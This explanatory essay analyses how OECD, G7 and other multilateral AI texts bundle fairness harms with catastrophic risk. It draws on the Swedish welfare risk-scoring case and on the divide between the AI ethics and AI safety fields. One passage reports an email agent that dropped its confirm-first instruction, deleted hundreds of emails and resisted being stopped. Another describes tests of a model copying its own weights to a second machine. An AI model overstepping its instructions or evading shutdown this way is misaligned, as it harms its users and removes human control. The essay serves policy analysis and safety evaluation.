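# How multilateral AI documents combine fairness harms with catastrophic risk

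## Two kinds of AI harm and how diplomatic texts combine them

Governments have been writing international documents about artificial intelligence since about 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles. Since then, the G7 has issued a code of conduct, the UN General Assembly has passed resolutions, the Council of Europe has adopted a treaty, and a series of AI summits has produced declarations. Most of these documents are soft law, meaning that states have agreed to them but are not legally bound by them.

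Many multilateral AI documents address two very different kinds of harm. Fairness harms, a subset of human rights harms, are discrimination, bias and unequal treatment or exclusion that AI systems cause or make worse. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bundling means treating both kinds of harm in one document, list or term, while separation means giving them different documents, institutions or levels of obligation.

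### A benefits model and a runaway agent

From 2013, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine learning system to give benefit applicants risk scores. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The benefits included the allowance for parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The agency refused to release data on the model, but its supervisory body gave a dataset to an investigative newsroom. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes the newsroom's method and results.

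The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model picked 5,082 of them, and the agency drew the other 1,047 at random. The random sample gives an estimate of how often each group makes mistakes on its applications. Women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model picked them more than 1.5 times as often. Among people who had made no mistakes, it picked women over 1.7 times as often as men, and people of foreign background 2.4 times as often as people of Swedish background.

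Whether this counts as unfair depends partly on the measure. Agencies tend to prefer predictive parity, which compares how often the model's flags are right in each group. By that measure the model did 1.20 times better on people of foreign background than on people of Swedish background, so people of Swedish background were at a disadvantage. An imperfect model usually cannot satisfy both measures when groups differ in how often they make mistakes. For example, two hypothetical groups might each have 1,000 people, with 200 mistaken applications in the first and 100 in the second. A model that catches half the mistakes in each group, and is right in half its flags in each, will wrongly flag 100 of the 800 blameless people in the first group (12.5%) and 50 of the 900 in the second (5.6%). This conflict between measures does not justify the gap for women, because women and men made mistakes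 equally often and the model's flags were also slightly less accurate for women.

The agency had its own fairness test. A group failed the first step only if its share of the people the model picked was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports ran the data through the whole procedure, and the model passed. The first threshold would have allowed the model to pick nearly four times as many women as men. So a government can endorse "fairness" in an international text without having decided what the word means.

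The agency answered that a wrong flag was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025 and closed it that November without ruling on whether the practice was lawful, because the agency had stopped using the model and had no plans to resume (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

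The other kind of harm is harder to illustrate because the cases people fear most have not happened, but a small example occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, an agent (software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself). She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was operating. By her account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* summarises, the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, which shortens the record of a long session to fit the model's working memory. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's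 public incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

This incident rests on one user's account, the damage was limited to some email, and Yue did eventually stop the agent. It still illustrates the mechanism, because an instruction the operator believed was in force was no longer there, and the ordinary way of stopping the system failed. People who work on catastrophic risk are thinking of much more capable systems running on machines that nobody can reach in time. Extrapolating from this incident to that scenario requires a forecast, whereas anyone with the right data could count the harm in Sweden group by group. Much of the argument between the two camps is about how much weight a forecast deserves.

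### The ethics and safety communities

Researchers who study fairness harms mostly work under the name "AI ethics", and those who study catastrophic risk under the name "AI safety". Both labels are loose. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the ethics side to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Ethics researchers tend to look for the causes of a system's failures in the institutions and historical inequalities around it, and to favour regulation and involving affected people as remedies. The field's two main conferences started in 2018.

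The safety side began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into a technical agenda that included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, shaped the field's priorities and brought it funding. Much of the work developed outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes as an intellectual ecosystem that the community built itself.

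The dispute predates ChatGPT. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) reported hostility between a "near-term" camp, which thought long-term concerns were overblown and a distraction, and people in a "long-term" camp who thought their problems far outweighed any nearer ones. If either view is correct, the other side's money looks badly spent. Funding intensified the dispute in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist causes, including AI safety, before his exchange went bankrupt.

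In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how the reaction drew wider attention to the tension between the two communities. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critical paper on language models, whose authors objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, as saying that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have", and names the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms as "real and present" and attributes them to the actions of people and corporations. It calls for rules on transparency,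 accountability and exploitative labour.

Two months later, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention fairness harms.

Roytburg and Miller describe each side's complaint about the other. The distraction argument is that attention to unlikely disasters draws talent, funding and concern away from harms that marginalised people already suffer, so justice has to wait until the speculative risks are dealt with. This holds only if the total supply of attention and money is fixed, a premise that researchers have since tested in experiments on public attention. The opposing complaint, the scoping argument, is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity"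 often lack the technical detail an engineer would need to act on them. That is a fair point about engineering, but it matters less for a benefits agency, which can stop using a model without solving any technical problem.

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They also found that 1% of authors sat on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with the divide between the fields, since the top 1% still sat on 52.9% of the paths when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled at random. By their keyword count, about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

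In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far the content of each of 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers engaged with the other field, and checked a subset by hand. They classified 95.4% of the papers as showing disengagement, which they describe as a deliberate refusal. That description seems too strong, because a paper on noisy training data falls into this category simply for having no reason to discuss discrimination. The remaining 163 papers are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without engaging with them.

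Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this last pattern "compartmentalized coexistence". It lets groups form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators without settling their differences. However, problems that fall between the fields get overlooked, and one side may borrow the other's concerns as rhetorical cover. They are writing about research, but their description also fits a declaration with one paragraph on bias and another on loss of control.

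### How a consensus text comes about

In the UN General Assembly, one state, the main sponsor, usually writes the first draft. According to the UN's *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for delegates, the sponsor can either negotiate informally first and then table the best version it can get, or table a draft at once and replace it with whatever the negotiations produce. UN Today explains that in the Human Rights Council the first version is called the "zero draft" and that its sponsors expect it to change. At a summit, the host government does the sponsor's job. This gives the host an advantage, because the harms it includes stay in the draft unless someone objects, while any it leaves out are added only if a delegation pushes for them.

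*The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, published by the advocacy group C-Fam, defines consensus as passing a text without a vote because nobody objects. The General Assembly can also vote, by a simple or two-thirds majority, according to the UN's *Action Phase*. A sponsor facing one stubborn delegation can therefore either call a vote and win it or drop the disputed phrase. The sponsor has a strong reason to drop it, because Assembly resolutions are only recommendations and much of their weight comes from the number of states behind them. Members spend hours on every word to get the widest possible agreement, according to the UN's explanation of its decision-making. A summit host normally has no vote to fall back on, since each country decides for itself whether to sign.

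A single objector can therefore get a phrase removed when the others want its support more than they want the phrase. A small state objecting alone may not succeed, but a state with large AI companies, or one that speaks for a bloc, has much more leverage over an AI text. Even a single word can divide delegations. According to a UN explainer, they split over whether to include "ceasefire" in a Security Council draft on Gaza in December 2023.

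Short of deleting a point, which is the bluntest option, negotiators can add "where appropriate", choose a vaguer noun, or move the point from the operative paragraphs, which contain a resolution's requests and decisions, to the preamble, which contains its reasons. They also rely heavily on "agreed language", wording that states accepted in an earlier text, because it avoids reopening the argument, so a phrase that survives one negotiation is likely to appear in later texts.

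How strongly a diplomatic text commits states depends heavily on its verbs. Suppose a resolution had applied to the Swedish benefits model. If states "recognise that AI can entrench discrimination", Försäkringskassan doesn't have to do anything. If they "call on" governments to publish the results of fairness tests, the agency has been asked to publish, but it has no deadline and nobody checks whether it does. If they also "request the Secretary-General to report next year" on which governments have published, the Secretary-General has a task and a deadline. A treaty can go further and state that each party "shall" publish, and a red line, which prohibits some use or behaviour outright, goes further still.

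Naming a harm in a text requires little of states, while acting on it requires money or limits their freedom of action. A sponsor who needs one more delegation's support can therefore offer to mention the harm that delegation cares about most, with almost no burden on anyone else. As a result, lists of harms in consensus texts are likely to grow faster than the commitments attached to them.

### Four ways of handling both harms

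A drafter with both kinds of harm on the table has roughly four options. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Way of handling both harms | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| One umbrella term | "We will promote trustworthy AI for the benefit of all." |
| One list of risks | "Developers should assess risks such as discriminatory outcomes, help with building weapons, and systems that evade human control." |
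| One document, separate paragraphs, unequal follow-up | "We recognise that AI can deepen discrimination." Then, two paragraphs later: "We will set up a network of institutes to test frontier AI for dangerous abilities." |
| Separate documents or institutions | "This convention concerns equal treatment in public services; a different body will examine loss of control." |

An umbrella term is a phrase broad enough for groups with different concerns to accept it. A civil rights lawyer can read "trustworthy" as a promise about the Swedish model, and an alignment researcher can read it as a promise about the runaway agent. A delegation that dislikes either subject has no particular word to strike out. It is also hard to show later that anyone has broken such a broad promise.

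Harms in a list are easier to remove, because each is named separately and an objector can delete one without rewriting the sentence. The remaining harms share a single verb, so they carry equal weight on paper. They can still be treated unequally later, for instance if the form on which companies report has detailed questions about weapons but only a general one about bias.

When the two harms are in separate paragraphs, readers can easily see whether they are treated unequally. The invented example provides for follow-up on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but only acknowledges discrimination. A text could just as easily include a binding duty on discrimination and only a sentence of concern about loss of control.

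Full separation lets each subject have its own experts and members, and a state that objects to one document can stay out of it without weakening the other. But one subject may never get a document, or may get one that few states join. Roytburg and Miller cite the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, as an example of one-sided coverage because it gives detailed guidance on fairness but doesn't address long-term catastrophic risk.

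Documents often mix these methods, with an umbrella term in the title and a list further down. A single label is therefore not enough to compare them. It helps to compare which harms each document names, what verb it uses for them, what follow-up it provides for, and who agreed to it.

The first question requires a fairly literal reading of the text. "Human rights" covers discrimination by implication, but a delegation that fought to include the word "bias" had a reason for wanting that word, and "safety" may or may not cover a system that resists being switched off. The verb shows whether states have described a problem or committed to act on it. Follow-up means any duty, test, report, institution or further meeting that the text sets in motion for a harm it names. It has to be checked separately for each harm, because a document can create an active new institution that works on only some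 of the harms mentioned in the preamble.

The breadth of an agreement is the number of parties that accept it, and its depth is how much it requires them to change. A host who wants more of one often has to give up some of the other. Combining harms in one text might ease this trade-off if states that care about different harms each get something from it, which political scientists call issue linkage. It also matters which states agree. A declaration on loss of control means less without the countries where the leading laboratories are, as does a promise about discrimination without the governments that run the benefit systems. A state can also join a consensus while putting on record, at adoption, that it reads a disputed word more narrowly than others do.

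## The OECD principles: fairness and robustness under "trustworthy AI"

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, covers fairness and robustness together under the term "trustworthy AI". More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out its substance. An OECD committee turned their output into a draft, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. Five of its ten short principles describe trustworthy AI and apply to everyone involved with AI, and the other five are recommendations to governments.

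The OECD principles define five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors", but not "trustworthy AI". The preamble presents trust largely as a condition for AI adoption, and trustworthiness as a potential "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This probably helped the text gain approval, since a government with little interest in discrimination or uncontrollable AI could still want its companies to sell AI.

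### Where the two concerns sit

Principle 1.2, headed "Human-centred values and fairness" in 2019, covers discrimination. Under this principle, AI actors (the organisations and people who build, deploy or operate AI systems) should respect values that include non-discrimination, equality, fairness and social justice. Principle 1.1 adds the goal of reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities". Principle 1.4 covers robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks.

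The 2019 principles do not mention weapons, very large-scale harm or systems that people cannot stop. Their closest reference to human control is "capacity for human determination", which appears in principle 1.2 as a safeguard for human rights. The 2019 text therefore combined discrimination with ordinary reliability, and catastrophic risk was at most implicit in the word "safety". Because "trustworthy AI" is a broad term, catastrophic risk could be added later without changing the name.

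The OECD principles link fairness and safety by listing "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" as risks for AI actors to manage throughout a system's life. They also state that the principles "should be considered as a whole". On paper, a government that works on bias but ignores safety, or the reverse, is therefore not following the text.

The recommendations to governments contain much less on either subject. They cover research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The only mention of bias is in a suggestion that governments consider funding representative open datasets to keep AI research free of bias. No recommendation deals directly with making AI systems safe. The closest is a suggestion to consider controlled testing environments, meant to help products move from research into use. The only other relevant text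 is a general request that governments "promote and implement" the five principles.

### What changed in 2024

The OECD (2024) reviewed the principles in a report that quotes the 2019 wording and gives reasons for most of the proposed changes. Ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May 2024.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heading of 1.2 | "Human-centred values and fairness" | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy" |
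| Place of non-discrimination in the list of values | After freedom, dignity, autonomy and privacy | First |
| Human control, in 1.2 | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Risks a system should not pose, in 1.4 | "unreasonable safety risk" | "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
| Stopping a system, in 1.4 | Nothing | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it |
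| Risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias (in 1.4) | Harmful bias; human rights "including safety, security, and privacy"; labour and intellectual property rights (in 1.5) |
| Bias in AI research, in 2.1 | "inappropriate bias" | "harmful bias" |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, identifies three new provisions on misinformation, the integrity of information, and stopping systems that misbehave. None is specifically about discrimination, and the changes on that subject revised existing wording.

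The most important of these changes is from "bias" to "harmful bias". The OECD explained that the text should target bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. The change is reasonable, because not every statistical skew hurts someone, but it also gives agencies another term to dispute. Försäkringskassan, which denied that a wrong flag was a disadvantage, could just as easily deny that its model's bias was harmful.

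### Loss of control or product safety?

The OECD's report proposed the new clause on stopping systems in response to discussion of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", and cited the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The principle does not include that phrase. Ministers agreed that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

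Without the background, this looks like ordinary product safety. A carmaker that can recall and fix a faulty braking system would satisfy it. The Swedish agency arguably would too, since its investigators could disregard a score and it eventually stopped using the model. Governments had already treated principle 1.4 as covering product safety and administrative procedure. The OECD's examples of how they carried it out include Canada's impact assessments for automated government decisions and laws on self-driving cars in Germany, Japan and four other countries.

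A clause written for loss of control would have to cover a system that works against the people trying to stop it, or that runs somewhere they can't reach. The 2024 clause requires only that a mechanism exist. It doesn't specify who must provide the mechanism or include a test of whether it works. Summer Yue eventually stopped her email agent by running to her computer, so a mechanism was arguably "in place" the whole time.

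The clause is best read as product-safety language prompted by the loss-of-control debate. It is broad enough to cover discriminatory models too, so it combines the two harms well but does little to control either. People who want shutdown tests can still cite it as agreed language.

### Who accepted the principles

All 38 OECD members adhere to the Recommendation. By December 2023, eight other countries had joined them: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When ministers adopted the revision, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU.

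China, India and Russia were not on the December 2023 list of adherents, but they belong to the G20. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. This spread the term "trustworthy AI" well beyond the OECD's members within weeks, but it did not make the additional countries adherents, so the OECD's expectations of adherents do not apply to them. The 2019 wording that the leaders welcomed also had no clause on stopping a system.

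UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is also soft law, but it states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The OECD principles do not rule out any specific use. UNESCO's 193 member states still adopted the Recommendation, perhaps partly because each government can decide that its own surveillance is not "mass" surveillance. Both of the uses it rules out are human rights harms and have little to do with losing control of an AI system.

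### Ten future risks

Governments' concerns about AI do not divide neatly into fairness harms and catastrophic risks. When the OECD asked adherents about advanced AI for its 2024 report, most respondents put cybersecurity threats and disinformation first, with discrimination and safety also among the major risks. Only seven answered the question, so the order means little.

The OECD had meanwhile set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, IBM's AI ethics leader; and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. The group identified 38 future risks through research, discussion and a survey, then narrowed them to ten.

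The OECD's (2024) summary of its June 2024 meeting records a disagreement much like the one between the ethics and safety communities. Several members wanted more work on artificial general intelligence (machines that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks), including on how people might struggle to keep control of it. Others thought the subject already got too much attention. One said that big technology companies often drive the discussion to help secure funding, and another wanted to prioritize the risks with the most evidence. The co-chairs and the OECD's staff suggested a study setting out the different sides of the loss-of-control debate.

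Members broadly agreed to leave present-day problems to other OECD groups. This division of work is a way of separating harms that the OECD's main text combines. It also disadvantages measured discrimination on a list of future risks, because that discrimination is already happening. Some members, however, wanted to study future inequities, such as the concentration of computing power in a few regions.

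The resulting report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, came out in November 2024. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a post about the report, lists the ten risks, which include cyberattacks, disinformation, competitive races, concentration of power, failures in critical systems, invasive surveillance and growing inequality. Discrimination and loss of control both fall under one entry, "misaligned objectives". That entry gives the example of a CV-screening tool that learns to repeat past discrimination, and also warns of "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous.

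The "misaligned objectives" entry links the two harms more closely than anything in the principles, because it attributes both to a system pursuing something other than what people intended. As an account of discrimination, this is incomplete. If a company's managers have preferred men for years, a tool that prefers men may be perfectly aligned with what the managers want, and the fault lies with the company. The entry leaves out such institutional causes. The separate entry on inequality does not cover them either, since it concerns unequal access to AI between rich and poor countries and people.

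The report's policy priorities include investing in AI safety and drawing "red lines". According to the post, governments should ban uses that can severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. These ideas come from expert-informed work, and governments have not written them into the Recommendation.

### Guidance that leaves the choice of risks to companies

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to NOVA BHRE's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is voluntary and advises companies on finding, preventing and remedying the harms they are involved in. It finally defines "trustworthy AI" as systems that "embody the OECD's AI Principles". This definition is circular because the principles are themselves principles for trustworthy AI.

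The guidance takes what the OECD calls a "risk-agnostic approach", so each company decides which risks matter most in its own case. However, it includes a box of high-risk uses, taken from other frameworks, that lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks first. The OECD also advises companies to develop processes for decommissioning AI systems safely.

Trade unions and civil society groups had commented on drafts, and they criticised the final guidance. TUAC, the unions' advisory body to the OECD, complained in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the guidance does not mention the many risks workers face from AI in the workplace. OECD Watch, a civil society network, objected in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance does not list and illustrate human rights, environmental and other harms. It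 still considered the guidance useful, partly because it covers steps that many parallel laws and standards miss.

The criticism is fair, since a union can hold a company to account for a named harm much more easily than for neglecting a general duty to look for harms. But the guidance has a stronger follow-up mechanism than the principles. It builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, under which government offices called National Contact Points deal with alleged violations. That mechanism suits fairness harms better than catastrophic ones, because a rejected job applicant can bring a complaint, but a complaint after a catastrophe comes too late to be much use.

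### What a government can do and still claim to follow the principles

The principles are not legally binding, but adherents are expected to "do their best to implement them". The main check is a survey in which national officials report twice a year on their own AI policies. By January 2024 the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. That is a lot of activity, but the count doesn't measure whether any system became fairer or safer. The OECD's five-year review gave the same assessment of all ten principles: "Evidence indicates progress by Adherents". The next report is due by 2029, and after that the OECD has to report only every ten years.

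Sweden adhered to the Recommendation in 2019, and its benefits agency kept using the risk-scoring model for years afterwards. The government could have cited the agency's fairness test and human investigators as evidence of compliance. Its defence would have been weakest on principle 1.3, which covers giving people the information they need to challenge a system's output, because the agency refused to release data on the model. But the Recommendation provides no way to bring a complaint against a government.

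The principles require just as little on catastrophic risk. A government with a leading AI company on its territory could publish a strategy, fund research and report both to the OECD without testing a frontier model or checking that anyone can shut one down. Several adherents told the OECD that the principles might not be enough without measures such as regulation, and one said that more work might be needed to assess how well the principles deal with frontier AI. The main difficulty adherents reported was turning such broad principles into practical measures.

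The best argument for the principles is that they influenced later texts. Israel and the UK based their own non-binding principles on them, and several other countries used them in national strategies. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both binding, adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system". That definition is one of the most precise parts of the Recommendation, and it prioritises neither fairness harms nor catastrophic risk.

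## The G7 Hiroshima code: bias and self-replication in one list

In October 2023 the G7 published the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code builds on the OECD principles but has a longer list of AI risks, with biological weapons and self-replicating models alongside discrimination. It also addresses a much smaller group, the organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems".

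G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. On 30 October that year, they welcomed the code and a shorter set of guiding principles. Only seven governments and the EU had to agree. The group included the United States, home to most of the leading AI laboratories, but not China.

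The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* have the same 11 headings as the code but no list of risks. They mention fairness, non-discrimination and harmful bias, but weapons and self-replication appear only in the code's more detailed text. Under the principles, organisations should not develop systems in ways that "enable criminal misuse". The code is weaker here because it has "promote" instead of "enable", and a model that writes working malware on request enables crime without promoting it.

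### Seven risks under one verb

The list comes under the first of the code's 11 actions, which covers testing. In designing their tests, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate".

The first entry is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, including the possibility that AI makes such weapons easier for non-state groups to develop or use. The second is offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Only this entry has the qualification that the capabilities can also help defenders, so a developer may have good reason to keep them. The third entry, on health and safety, covers what systems do when they interact or use tools, such as interfering with critical infrastructure.

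The fourth entry concerns models that copy themselves or train other models. It is the shortest and includes no explanation of the harm that would follow. The usual worry is that people could not easily shut down a model that kept spreading to new machines, so this entry is the closest in the list to loss of control, a term that does not appear there. The entry also covers developers' routine use of large models to train smaller ones.

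The fifth entry covers "societal risks" and risks to individuals and communities, including harmful bias and discrimination and breaches of privacy and data protection law. The G7 used the phrase "harmful bias" half a year before ministers put it into the OECD principles. The sixth entry covers threats to democratic values and human rights, with disinformation and privacy as examples. The last entry is the risk of one event setting off a chain reaction that affects up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That is the largest scale of harm in the list, but it is far smaller than the extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had warned about that May.

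The code applies the same weak wording, "devote attention", to all seven risks. A developer can devote attention to a risk without testing for it, and "as appropriate" lets the developer skip a risk. Some discretion is sensible, since a small translation model is unlikely to help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but the code has no rule for deciding when a risk is too remote to test for.

A stronger sentence after the list commits organisations to work with others to assess and adopt measures against these risks, "in particular systemic risks". The code does not define "systemic". *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to report on their compliance, defines a systemic risk as one that could seriously affect a value chain or society as a whole. Both an AI-assisted attack on a power grid and discrimination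 by a model that thousands of employers use would qualify, so the phrase doesn't clearly favour either kind of harm. The list is also broader than the one in the EU's later code for general-purpose AI.

### What a developer should do about a listed risk

Under the code, developers should test a system at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The methods include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers should test in secure environments, keep records of their datasets and decisions so that they can trace problems to their source, and reduce the risks they find.

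After release, developers should watch for misuse and new flaws, and the code suggests paying outsiders who report them. Every significant new release should come with a public transparency report covering the system's abilities and limits, its evaluations and its red-teaming results. Developers should also share information about dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers. A separate action covers security, including the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

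The code says developers should use red-teaming to evaluate a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which implies that some models are unfit, but it sets no common standard, so each developer sets its own. The preamble comes closer to a red line. It says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and calls such systems "not acceptable". However, it does not define "substantial" or say who decides whether a system is unacceptable.

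Bias gets more explicit follow-up than the catastrophic risks. It appears again in the actions on transparency reports, research and training data, while weapons and self-replication are not named after the first action. Counting only named mentions overstates the difference somewhat, because "safety", "security" and "dangerous capabilities" cover both weapons and self-replication, and protecting model weights mainly guards against theft and misuse.

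### A test for bias and a test for replication

Suppose employers use a general-purpose model to shortlist job applicants, and its developer wants to test it for discrimination. The developer gives it applications from 500 women and 500 men, with 200 qualified people in each group. The model shortlists 150 women, 120 of them qualified, and 200 men, 160 of them qualified.

The guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions two standard measures that apply here. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that gets the favourable result, which is 30% for women and 40% for men. Equalized odds makes the same comparison separately for qualified and unqualified applicants. The model shortlists 60% of qualified women against 80% of qualified men, and 10% of unqualified women against 13% of unqualified men. It fails both measures. The developer can retrain the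 model, test it again on new applications and publish the figures without helping anyone to do harm.

For a replication test, the developer might run the same model as an agent on a sealed-off network and ask it to get hold of its own weights, copy them to a second machine and start a working copy there. Twenty failures in 20 attempts would not rule out that the model can sometimes succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a success rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

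A biased shortlist causes harm over many decisions, so an average is a useful measure of it. With self-replication, one success might be enough to cause harm. A replication test result also goes out of date sooner, because better tools could let the same model succeed a few months later. On the other hand, the test measures what a model can do when told to, and a model that can copy itself may never try. A developer can get some early warning by recording how many of the steps toward replication the model completes.

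The code's sequence of testing, mitigation, monitoring and disclosure broadly fits both harms, but the importance of each step differs between them. A secure environment is essential for the replication test, because a success could otherwise put a copy beyond the developer's reach. For the bias test, security matters much less than realistic applications. Monitoring after release works well for bias, because an employer can compare shortlists every month and stop using the model, but it may come too late for a model that has already spread. Full disclosure is also riskier for replication, since a detailed account of how a model copied itself could help someone repeat it.

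For self-replication, the most useful addition would be to decide before the test which result would stop the release. Bias depends heavily on how people use a model. One that passes a bias test on job applicants may still be biased when it assesses benefit claims, so whoever deploys it has to test it again. The code is mainly for developers, and only for those with the most advanced systems. It would not have applied to Försäkringskassan's risk-scoring model, which was not a frontier system.

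### A questionnaire that names bias but not weapons

In the code, the G7 governments committed to developing proposals for monitoring tools. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, they asked the OECD to work on this, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the resulting questionnaire on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer its 39 questions voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers.

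The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has detailed questions on bias and a vague one on weapons, though governments worried about frontier AI might have been expected to do the opposite.

| Risk in the code's list | Named again in a later action? | Named in the 2025 questionnaire? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | No | No |
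| Offensive cyber capabilities | No, only the security of the developer's own systems | No, only the security of the developer's own systems |
| Health and safety, including critical infrastructure | "Safety" in general | "Safety" in general |
| Self-replication and training other models | No | No |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Yes, in three actions | Yes, in three questions |
| Democratic values and human rights | Yes, including disinformation and privacy | Human rights, disinformation and privacy |
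| Chain reactions | No | No, but one question covers "systemic risks" |

The three questions that name bias cover how an organisation reduces it in training and data collection, whether its public documents assess it, and what research it supports. The imbalance most likely arises because the questions closely follow the wording of the 11 actions, and the list of seven risks appears in the explanatory text of only one action.

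A company can still report on weapons or replication, because the first section has open questions about how it classifies risks and tests its systems. One report on the website for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists help with "cyber or chemical and biological attacks" alongside "differential performance across user groups". Its entry on control concerns inadequate human review and unclear escalation procedures rather than a system that evades its operators. A company could complete the whole questionnaire without mentioning weapons or replication, but it would have to address bias to answer every question in full.

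### Who reported, and what they reported

Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025, and 25 by 1 May 2026. Nine of the 25 are Japanese and seven are American, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for which the risk of self-replicating models is presumably not relevant.

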